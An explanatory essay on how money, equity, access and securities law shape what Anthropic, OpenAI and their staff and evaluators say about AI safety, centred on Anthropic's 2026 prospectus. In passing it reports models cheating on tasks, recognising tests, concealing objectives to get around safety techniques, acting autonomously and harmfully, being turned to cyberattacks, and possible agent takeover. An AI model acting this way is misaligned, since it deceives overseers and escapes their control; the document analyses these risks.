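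*Anthropic’s potential $2 trillion IPO could turn staff into millionaires* (Fore, 2026) reports that some candidates spend more than $4,000 on private coaching to get hired at Anthropic, so the company's interview question about its stock falling to zero may do little to screen out people who come for the money.

The company's reported worry about such people is reasonable. Anthropic had roughly 940 employees at the end of 2024, so at least 82% of its present staff joined later. Investors valued the company at $61.5 billion by March 2025, according to The Decoder's *Some Anthropic staffers are poised to become millionaires this month*. The founders' reasons for leaving OpenAI in 2021 are little evidence of why these later employees joined.

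About half of Anthropic's employees take part in a program in which the company matches their gifts of shares, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic commits 5% of its stock to new 'public benefit' fund* (2026). People who joined before May 17, 2024, can pledge up to half of their vested shares, and the company adds three shares for each one. If an early employee with $40 million in vested shares pledges half, charities will get $20 million from the employee and $60 million from Anthropic. A 10% fall in the share price before the gift would cost the employee $2 million and the charities $8 million. The founders' pledge has a similar effect.

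### OpenAI's exit agreements

In May 2024, Vox reported that OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign an agreement with a lifelong non-disparagement clause, which barred them from criticizing the company. They also could not reveal that the agreement existed. Those who refused to sign could lose all their vested equity, which they had already earned. Employees who leave a job ordinarily lose only their unvested equity, which is a reward for future work.

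Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI governance researcher, had resigned the month before because he no longer trusted OpenAI to behave responsibly as its systems approached human-level ability. Alexander writes that Kokotajlo refused to sign, although this could have cost him $2 million in equity. Kokotajlo said the equity was about 85% of his family's net worth.

The day after Vox's report, Sam Altman wrote that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would. He said he was embarrassed by the clause and had not known about it. Vox then published company documents, some with his signature, that gave OpenAI broad power to cancel former employees' equity or bar them from selling it in tender offers. He may not have read every provision, but his signature makes his ignorance harder to excuse. Within days, OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their vested equity and released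 most of them from their promise not to criticize the company. Kokotajlo could therefore keep his shares, though he had expected to lose them when he refused to sign.

Agreements like this distort what the public hears. Suppose 20 people leave a company and ten of them think it is reckless. If nine of the ten sign, outsiders hear from one critic while the other 19 say nothing. Since the agreement is secret, outsiders may conclude that nearly everyone left on good terms. The founders can then praise the company's safety culture with hardly anyone who worked there contradicting them.

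In June 2024, Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind asked AI companies in an open letter to stop using such agreements to suppress criticism about risks. Some still worked at OpenAI and signed anonymously. The next month, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that his company had included non-disparagement terms in some severance agreements. He said Anthropic had never tied the terms to vested equity, was removing them and would not enforce old ones against people with safety concerns. Anthropic's terms were much milder than OpenAI's, but they might also have kept some critics quiet.

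Former employees can also have new financial interests. Jan Leike, who helped lead OpenAI's research on controlling superintelligent AI, resigned in May 2024, complained publicly that the company had put products ahead of safety, and joined Anthropic, a competitor, the same month. His criticism may have been entirely right, but his new employer gained from it. Such moves are common, and SignalFire found that engineers were eight times more likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic than to go the other way.

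### Jacob Coxon's resignation and Evan Hubinger's reply

Jacob Coxon's case is easier to interpret because he left the industry altogether. Coxon, a 27-year-old who worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model, had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he announced his resignation on September 8, 2026, and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". His post drew more than 100 million views.

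Coxon had been at Anthropic for four months, and employees have to stay for six before any of their stock vests. He told Axios that he no longer had anything to gain from "juicing up Anthropic's valuation", as Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reports. The size of his award is not public. If it had been $10 million, vesting evenly over four years, another two months of work would have brought him

$10 million × (6 ÷ 48) = $1.25 million,

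and he would have needed to stay for the full four years to collect the rest.

Jacob Coxon still had equity in OpenAI and could have gained from attacking its competitor, but he attacked OpenAI in the same words, and the measures he wanted would have slowed both companies. According to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*, he called for more coordination between them and suggested a temporary pause in making models more capable.

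Coxon's complaint was also narrower than the headlines implied. He said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat its competitors, but he feared it would under pressure. He also thought "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China sometimes helped people justify going faster. These concerns fit the earlier example of a two-company race.

The next day, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with him. Hubinger put the chance that AI would kill all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. He believed Anthropic was trying its best, but wrote that it did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence" and was not clearly on track to find one. Solving alignment here means making sure that an AI far more capable than people would do what people want.

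Hubinger's second statement deserves more weight than his 10% estimate. The estimate is a warning about AI in general, which critics could dismiss as advertising. The second statement is an admission about his own employer, made ten weeks before it sold shares to the public. A company that claims to be more careful than its rivals gains little from news that the employees responsible for safety have no plan. Hubinger's post also shows that an Anthropic employee could say this openly, although thezvi reports that the company discourages its staff from discussing extinction in public.

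A financial stake does not always keep insiders quiet, and Hubinger is the best example. Other examples are the anonymous OpenAI employees who signed the 2024 letter and Holden Karnofsky, who admitted that Anthropic's old scaling policy put pressure on staff to find its models safe. These cases do not show how many others stayed silent.

### Why giving up money does not make a witness right

Someone who gives up money to say something probably believes it. But the belief can still be mistaken, as a calculation with invented numbers shows. Suppose that a listener thinks there is a 70% chance that a critic of an AI company is sincere. Sincere critics turn out to be right 60% of the time, and insincere ones 30% of the time. The chance that this critic is right is

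(0.70 × 0.60) + (0.30 × 0.30) = 51%.

The critic then gives up several million dollars, and the listener becomes 95% sure of his sincerity. The chance that he is right rises to

(0.95 × 0.60) + (0.05 × 0.30) = 58.5%.

However much he sacrifices, the figure can never pass 60%, because that is how often sincere critics are right.

A sincere witness is much more likely to be right about things they have seen personally. Coxon said that models now often recognize when someone is testing them, which he called "just a daily fact of working with these AIs". If he is sincere, he is very likely right about that. For the same reason, Anthropic can fairly cite his statement that he had not seen it compromise safety. His claim that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade is a forecast, and working on pretraining gave him only some of the knowledge he would need to make it.

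The people who resign in protest are also an unusual sample. If 100 researchers estimate the risk of catastrophe and their estimates scatter widely around the truth, the first to resign will probably be among those with the highest estimates, so the public hears a figure that is too high even if everyone is honest. Kokotajlo, who thinks there is about an 80% chance that AI kills everyone, is a possible example. The employees who stay are unrepresentative in the other direction. An anonymous survey of everyone who had worked at a company in the past five years, whatever equity they held, would be better evidence than either group's public statements.

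Leaving a company can also give someone a new financial interest. Kokotajlo now runs a nonprofit that warns about AI, and it would struggle to raise money if he concluded that the danger was small. His interest is tiny compared with a founder's, but it likewise gives him a reason not to change his position.

### Evaluators who need permission

Outside evaluators can avoid owning shares in the companies they test, but they still depend on those companies for access. A company's best closed models run on computers it controls, so it decides who may test a model before release, for how long, with which safeguards switched off and under what confidentiality terms.

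The nonprofit Model Evaluation and Threat Research tested OpenAI's GPT-5 before its release in August 2025. It worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's legal and communications teams had to approve the published account. The nonprofit disclosed this itself, and said it had accepted no such condition for its other published reports. Readers could not tell what the report would have said if the results had been worse, although the approval requirement does not mean that OpenAI changed the findings.

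Even without censorship, evaluators have a reason to prefer tests that models pass. Suppose a company always invites an evaluator back after a pass, but only half the time after a failure. If 30% of the company's new models are dangerous, and a strict test catches 80% of those while an easy test catches 40%, an evaluator who uses the easy test is more likely to be invited back.

| | Strict test | Easy test |
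| --- | --- | --- |
| Chance that a model fails | 30% × 80% = 24% | 30% × 40% = 12% |
| Chance of losing access after each test | 12% | 6% |
| Average number of models tested before losing access | 1 ÷ 0.12 ≈ 8.3 | 1 ÷ 0.06 ≈ 16.7 |
| Dangerous models missed in that time | 0.5 | 3 |

The evaluator with the easy test keeps its access twice as long, and each evaluator catches two dangerous models on average. The lenient evaluator's staff could honestly believe that staying on good terms with the company lets them do more good. The company also gets more passes to announce. After a few years, most of the evaluators with experience of frontier models would be lenient, even though nobody had agreed to cheat.

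The example depends on companies dropping evaluators who find problems, and they do not always do so. Model Evaluation and Threat Research reported in April 2025 that OpenAI's o3 model had cheated on some of its tasks. OpenAI still let the group test GPT-5 and gave it access to the model's written reasoning. Shutting out a well-known critic may embarrass a company, so the pressure is probably stronger on small, little-known evaluators.

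In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let evaluators work inside the companies. Those evaluators would have a stronger position with a fixed term of several years, which would remove the threat in the table because neither company could end their access over a failed test. They would also need the right to publish findings without approval, after removing trade secrets and details that could help criminals. A rule against taking a job at the company for a year or two afterward would help too. In August, Anthropic was offering staff software engineers base salaries of $320,000 to $405,000, before any stock, and an evaluator who hopes for such an offer has a reason to avoid displeasing the company.

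Some outside research needs no permission. Delaney and colleagues note that academics don't need the largest models to improve techniques for understanding what happens inside models. Researchers can also download open-weight models and test them however they like. But the results may not apply to a closed model with different training and abilities, so this work can't replace testing the models that companies are about to release.

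### Safety research paid for with Anthropic shares

Outside researchers also need salaries, and much of the money for AI safety may soon come from people who got rich from AI. In October 2026, Anthropic said it would commit 5% of its shares to a new public benefit fund, and 2% more each time its value rose by half above a baseline it had not yet disclosed. Together with the founders' pledges and the matched employee gifts, this would put about 20% of the company toward public purposes, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new ‘public benefit fund’*. TechCrunch estimated the total at about $156 billion, Dagens PS reported in *Därför leder Anthropics IPO till en boom för välgörenhet*.

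Nobody knows how much of this will go to AI safety, since the donors have many other interests and the founders can revoke their pledges. If it were only 5%, it would come to

$156 billion × 5% = $7.8 billion.

KSL reports that Coefficient Giving, the grant-maker formerly called Open Philanthropy, has given away a little over $8 billion across all its causes since 2014.

Gifts from Anthropic's shareholders could fund research on topics that companies neglect. Delaney and colleagues warned that research on these topics, such as interactions between AI systems, might progress slowly unless governments, philanthropists or universities paid for it.

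Some recipients of Anthropic employees' donations may have to review the company. Anthropic's scaling policy requires that outside reviewers have no financial interest in it. Karnofsky has written that Anthropic employees "could be a major source of donations" for the kinds of nonprofits that might do the reviewing, according to Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?*. A reviewer that owns no Anthropic shares could therefore meet the requirement even if its budget depended on donations from employees with large shareholdings.

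The donors may also favor organizations that share their outlook. Karnofsky argues for reducing risk in ways that don't slow companies down. A donor who agrees with him might pay for better tests but not for a campaign to stop AI development. Holly Elmore, director of the campaign group PauseAI US, has accused Coefficient Giving of refusing to fund her group "because they serve Anthropic's interests". Elmore is not neutral, since her group was refused funding, and a grant-maker could simply think that her campaign would fail. Coefficient Giving's predecessor also funded AI safety work before Anthropic existed, so its interest in the subject did not come from the company. Transformer discloses that Coefficient Giving is its main funder, so it too has a stake in this dispute.

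Coefficient Giving's founders, Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, have dealt with part of their conflict of interest. Moskovitz, who also co-founded Facebook, was an early investor in Anthropic. A spokesperson told the New York Times that the couple moved their Anthropic stake to a nonprofit in 2025 so that they would not profit from it personally. But the nonprofit will still have more money for charitable work if Anthropic's share price rises. Selling the shares and investing the money elsewhere would remove that interest too.

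The public benefit fund raises a more serious problem because Anthropic will own it. The company says the fund will not pay for lobbying or political donations, and that the company will publish details of how it is governed. A rule against grants to any organization that evaluates Anthropic would be just as useful.

Evaluators can protect themselves by limiting how much they take from any one company's shareholders. If a nonprofit with a $10 million budget gets $4 million from Anthropic employees, a harsh report that drove those donors away would cost it 40% of its income and probably many of its staff. If it accepted no more than $500,000 from them, it could absorb the loss and carry on. But it would have to turn down millions of dollars that it could spend on safety research, so few nonprofits will adopt such a limit unless companies, governments or other donors make it a condition of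 being trusted to evaluate.

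## What companies say when false statements are punishable

Independent evaluators are one check on what AI companies say about safety, and the threat of having to pay for a false statement is another. A founder who exaggerates a model's safety in an interview usually risks little more than embarrassment, but the same exaggeration in a prospectus can cost the company billions of dollars.

In September 2026, shortly before Anthropic published its prospectus, the small news site The State of AI argued that existential risk had been "an unusually cheap thing for Anthropic to discuss" because talking about it set the company apart from its competitors. It said Anthropic's officers and directors would now have to sign a document describing the risks.

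### What investors can sue over

Under the Securities Act of 1933, people who buy shares in a public offering can sue if the prospectus contains an important false statement or misleads by leaving out something important. They do not have to prove that the company meant to deceive. Directors, the executives who signed and the banks that sold the shares may also have to pay, unless they show they checked the facts with reasonable care. Dario and Daniela Amodei both sit on Anthropic's board, so they face this risk personally.

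The most an investor can recover is the offer price. Anthropic's offering consisted of 980 million shares at $83 each, according to Moran's *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street* (2026). If a false statement came to light and the share price fell to $50, investors could claim up to

980 million × ($83 − $50) ≈ $32.3 billion.

Anthropic could reduce this by showing that something else caused part of the fall.

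Investors cannot use the law more than three years after the offering, so it would not help them if a hidden danger became apparent in 2030. They must also show that their shares came from the offering, which is hard for someone who bought on the stock exchange, because Anthropic's insiders could sell other shares there from the first day.

The staff of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) review a prospectus before the public sees it, and can ask the company to support a claim or describe a risk more fully. Anthropic revised its confidential draft five times before publishing it on October 26, according to *Anthropic’s S-1* in National Law Review. But the SEC's staff do not certify that a prospectus is accurate. Anthropic states on the cover of its filing that no regulator has "passed upon the accuracy or adequacy" of the prospectus, and that saying otherwise is a crime.

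The law also restricts how a company promotes its shares before an offering. Anthropic's notice announcing its draft in June was seven sentences long and included a statement that it was not an offer to sell anything.

### How little a listed risk reveals

Warning investors about a risk is a company's best defense against a later lawsuit, so companies have a reason to list every risk they can think of. Suppose that leaving out a risk would cost a company $30 billion in lawsuits if the harm occurred, while listing it would cost $10 million by putting off a few buyers. The company should list the risk whenever the chance of harm is above

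$10 million ÷ $30 billion ≈ 0.03%,

or about one in 3,000. A listed risk is therefore strong evidence that the company could not rule the harm out. It is weak evidence that the company expects it, because a company would list a 0.1% risk and a 25% risk alike.

The number of pages is even less informative. *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*, from Boston 25 News, reports that risk factors fill 93 pages of Anthropic's 335-page filing, or about 28%, compared with 38 pages for SpaceX. But many of Anthropic's pages cover ordinary problems, such as losing key staff or facing local opposition to data centers. Jay Ritter, who studies public offerings at the University of Florida, told CBS News that long lists of risks are common.

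Anthropic's lawyers probably had to list human extinction as a risk in the company's prospectus because its own people had already talked about it in public. Dario Amodei has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at 10% to 25%, according to *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026). If the prospectus had left the danger out and governments had then restricted AI because of it, investors who lost money could have quoted Amodei's estimate in court.

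Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) called the end of civilization "a doozy of a risk factor" and raised the question of how the lawyers would word it. However it is worded, the warning in the prospectus does little to confirm the founders' earlier warnings, because those warnings are probably why it was included.

### What Anthropic admits about its own models

The prospectus is more informative about Anthropic's own models. According to Nolan, the company says its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure how well aligned they are "may decline as a result". The models also do a growing share of Anthropic's research, including on safety, so a misaligned model could undermine the work meant to make later models safe. According to CBS News, Anthropic says flaws passed on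 this way could be "difficult to detect or remediate".

Wang and Soni report that Anthropic also told investors that models sometimes develop unexpected abilities in training, and that it may not discover them until after a model has caused a serious incident. According to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*, the company says it makes judgment calls about whether a model is safe enough to release and cannot guarantee that it will identify the abilities it should restrict. Its safeguards could also become outdated, or someone could switch them off by accident.

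Securities law encourages companies to disclose problems that have already happened. Facebook warned investors that misuse of its users' data could harm its business when it already knew that the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had misused such data. In 2023, the federal appeals court that covers California let investors sue over the warning. The Supreme Court dismissed Facebook's appeal the next year without deciding the issue.

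A company based in San Francisco therefore has good reason not to describe past events as mere possibilities. Anthropic says in its risk factors that its models have already acted autonomously, in some cases harmfully, according to Kommersant's *Anthropic заявила о планах привлечь до $90 млрд на IPO*. The company also describes a Chinese state-sponsored group that manipulated its programming tool, Claude Code, to try to break into roughly 30 targets. A few of the attacks succeeded, NDTV Profit reports.

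These admissions are better evidence than the general warning about extinction, because they concern Anthropic's own products and customers would not like reading them. They also weaken the company's safety assurances. If Anthropic later calls a new model its best aligned so far, customers should remember that it told investors it might be getting worse at measuring alignment.

### The prospectus and the public warnings

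The table compares the prospectus with what Anthropic's leaders and staff said elsewhere. Their statements come from Nolan, Boston 25 News, The State of AI and Moran.

| Subject | In public | In the prospectus |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Extinction | Amodei puts the chance at 10% to 25% | Advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" |
| Loss of control | Amodei said in September that AI might be able to lead a swarm of agents that could take over the internet within 6 to 12 months | AI could "take harmful actions independently and at scale without human intervention" |
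| Alignment | Evan Hubinger wrote that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for superintelligence | Anthropic's ability to measure alignment "may decline" |
| Slowing down | Amodei wrote that an extra year or two "could greatly reduce the risk" | Frequent releases are "inherent to remaining at the frontier of AI development" |

The public statements are more precise. Amodei gave a percentage for extinction and a date for the swarm of agents, whereas "could" and "may" fit almost any probability.

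The prospectus also associates Anthropic less closely with the fear of extinction than Hubinger did. The State of AI quotes him as writing, "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". Nolan reports that the prospectus describes this as a concern "within our organization". Investors could take that to mean only a few employees are worried, although the chief executive shares the concern.

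Anthropic also says the danger it warns of arises particularly if people misuse or weaponize AI, or let it work with a high degree of autonomy, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. But Anthropic sells agents that work with growing autonomy, so its business is helping to bring about the last of these conditions.

### Whether the filing is frank or evasive

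Nolan calls the filing "perhaps the wildest set of risk disclosures" from any company preparing to go public. Wang and Soni write that few companies, if any, have suggested to investors that their technology could cause human extinction. On this reading, Anthropic told prospective investors about dangers that most companies would have left out.

thezvi, who thinks the filing plays down the danger, points out that it mentions existential risk only in the passive voice and treats alignment mostly as a mundane problem. He also thinks the company plays down how much it would be willing to sacrifice for safety.

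The tone is weak evidence for his view, because risk factors are supposed to explain how investors could lose money. Boston 25 News reports that Anthropic says AI could progress "beyond our ability to evaluate and safeguard new models", and that this could adversely affect its business. That is a very mild way to describe losing control of a dangerous technology, but lawyers normally write these sections that way.

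His point about sacrifice is more serious. Anthropic calls its safety work "resource-intensive" but warns investors only in general terms that it may put its mission ahead of profit. On the first day of trading, Amodei promised to take "as long as is necessary" over safety, according to Hindustan Times. If he would stop for two years, investors would have wanted to know that before they paid $83 a share. Either the promise is weaker than it sounds, or Anthropic could have told investors more about what keeping the promise might cost them.

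Some statements in a prospectus carry almost as little legal risk as a speech. For example, Anthropic says "we believe" that the market will reward reliable, trustworthy and secure AI. The Supreme Court ruled in 2015 that an honestly held opinion in such a document is not a false statement just because it turns out to be wrong. Investors would have to show that the company did not hold the opinion, or that it left out facts that made the opinion misleading. Anthropic's statement is therefore decent evidence that the company believes customers will pay for safety, but not that they will.

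The prospectus also promotes the company. Boston 25 News says Anthropic presents the offering as a step toward reducing the dangers of AI. In a letter to investors, the founders wrote that they started the company largely to help the world gain AI's benefits and "avoid its dangers".

In the filing, Anthropic writes frankly about what it has already seen but only vaguely about what it fears could happen. The law would lead any careful company to write this way, since investors can more easily prove that a company hid an incident than that it understated a forecast.

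The filing also provides some evidence that Anthropic's principles could hurt its business. According to Nolan, the company says its dispute with the Pentagon could cause "significant reputational harm" however the court case ends, and could lead customers to delay purchases or buy nothing. In August, a federal district court largely sided with Anthropic. In September, an appeals court upheld the Pentagon's "supply chain risk" label, and Anthropic asked for a rehearing. The disclosure supports Amodei's claim that refusing the Pentagon's terms was a real gamble, although a listed risk is again only a possibility.

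### SpaceX and OpenAI

Wang and Soni report that only about 38 of the 277 pages in the main body of SpaceX's prospectus were about risk, even though it covered rockets and satellites as well as xAI. That is 14%, compared with 31% in Anthropic's September draft. The gap does not show that xAI's models are safer, since xAI received an F in the AI Safety Index and Elon Musk has publicly put the chance that AI annihilates humanity at up to 20%. Companies that face similar dangers under the same law can still describe them at very different lengths.

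OpenAI's draft prospectus is still confidential. If the company publishes one, readers could compare the risk factors with its November appeal about superintelligence.

### Speeches after the listing

Now that Anthropic is a public company, its essays and interviews carry more legal risk too. Investors can sue over a false statement made anywhere if it misled the market, but they must prove that the speaker knew it was false or was reckless about whether it was true.

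The SEC has penalized a company over safety assurances before. After a Boeing 737 MAX crashed in 2018, Boeing told the public that the plane was "as safe as any airplane that has ever flown the skies". A second 737 MAX crashed a few months later. The SEC said Boeing had known that part of the flight control system posed a continuing safety problem. In 2022, Boeing agreed to pay $200 million and its former chief executive $1 million, without admitting or denying the findings.

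Courts are more forgiving of vague statements, which they often treat as ordinary sales talk. They would probably treat Amodei's promise that Anthropic "will not bend" to pressure this way, but they could check his statement about the six-week training delay against the company's records.

The threat of lawsuits can also make companies less informative. A chief executive who could be sued for saying that a model fails 2% of the time might instead say that the company takes safety seriously. Investors would then hear fewer false statements, but also fewer useful true ones.

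### Laws on deceptive safety claims

Other rules cover statements to customers, regulators and the public.

| Rule | What it punishes | Penalty | Who enforces it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Federal Trade Commission Act | Claims that mislead consumers about something important | Usually an order first, then fines for breaking it | Federal Trade Commission |
| SB 53, California | Materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how a developer manages it | Up to $1 million per violation | California's attorney general |
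| EU AI Act | Misleading information given in response to an official request | Up to 3% of annual worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher | European Commission |
| White House accord, September 2026 | Nothing | None | Nobody |

SB 53 comes closest to a law against safety-washing. It requires large developers to follow the safety plans they publish. But a developer can change its plan if it publishes the new version and explains why, so the law would not have stopped Anthropic from dropping its promise to pause. The law also excuses false statements that a company made reasonably and in good faith, which protects a founder whose motivated reasoning is plausible enough.

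The maximum fine is tiny for a frontier lab. At its third-quarter pace, Anthropic takes in $1 million in less than eight minutes. The European fine could be much larger. Anthropic's revenue in 2025 was $4.6 billion, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report quoted by thezvi, and 3% of that is

$4.6 billion × 3% = $138 million.

A fine based on 2026 revenue could be many times higher.

In 2024, the Federal Trade Commission accused Evolv, which sells AI-powered security scanners to schools, of exaggerating how well they detected weapons. One scanner had missed a seven-inch knife that a student later used in a stabbing. Evolv agreed to stop making unsupported claims and let some schools cancel their contracts, but it paid no fine. The same year, Texas settled with Pieces Technologies, which sells AI to hospitals, over claims that its product made severe errors less than once in 100,000 cases.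 Pieces paid no fine either.

Both companies had made claims that officials could test. A claim that a scanner finds weapons is much easier to disprove than a claim that AI models will stay under human control, so these laws are most useful against assurances that customers could eventually check themselves.

No frontier lab appears to have paid a penalty for a misleading claim about catastrophic risk. Moran reports that a group of advocacy organizations is suing Anthropic and other developers, accusing them of knowingly building models capable of catastrophic harm. The complaint is mainly about what the companies built, so a court could reject it without deciding whether their safety claims were honest.

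The FTC may come closer to answering that question because, unlike outside researchers, it can demand companies' internal documents, including unpublished test results. On September 30, 2026, an official confirmed to Reuters that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies. An investigation does not show that any of them did anything wrong.

### Audits and the White House accord

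Investors rely on a company's accounts partly because an outside auditor has checked them. After the energy company Enron collapsed in an accounting scandal, Congress passed a law in 2002 that made chief executives personally certify their companies' accounts and created a body to inspect auditors. Companies still choose and pay their auditors, but an auditor who approves false accounts can face fines or lose the right to audit.

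AI safety claims face much weaker checks. California's SB 1047, which was vetoed, would have required yearly outside audits. SB 53 instead requires large developers to disclose how much outside evaluators were involved in assessing a new model, so a company can comply by saying that none were involved.

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord that includes internal safety controls, an external auditor and oversight by a board committee. Trump called it "morally binding", but no court can enforce it. If a company can choose its auditor and replace one who finds problems, the auditor will have the same reason to be lenient as an evaluator who needs the company's permission.

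Deceptive-claims law could still give the accord some force. If a company falsely tells customers that it follows the accord, the FTC could treat the statement as deceptive, as it has done with broken privacy promises, which were also voluntary. In 2012, the FTC issued an order against Facebook for misleading users about their privacy but did not fine it. Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion in 2019, after the FTC concluded that it had broken the order.

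That took seven years, and Facebook's promises were specific enough for the FTC to show that it had broken them. A company that promises only "robust" controls would be much harder to catch. The accord would be easier to enforce if each company published what its auditor would test, how often, and what result would stop a release.
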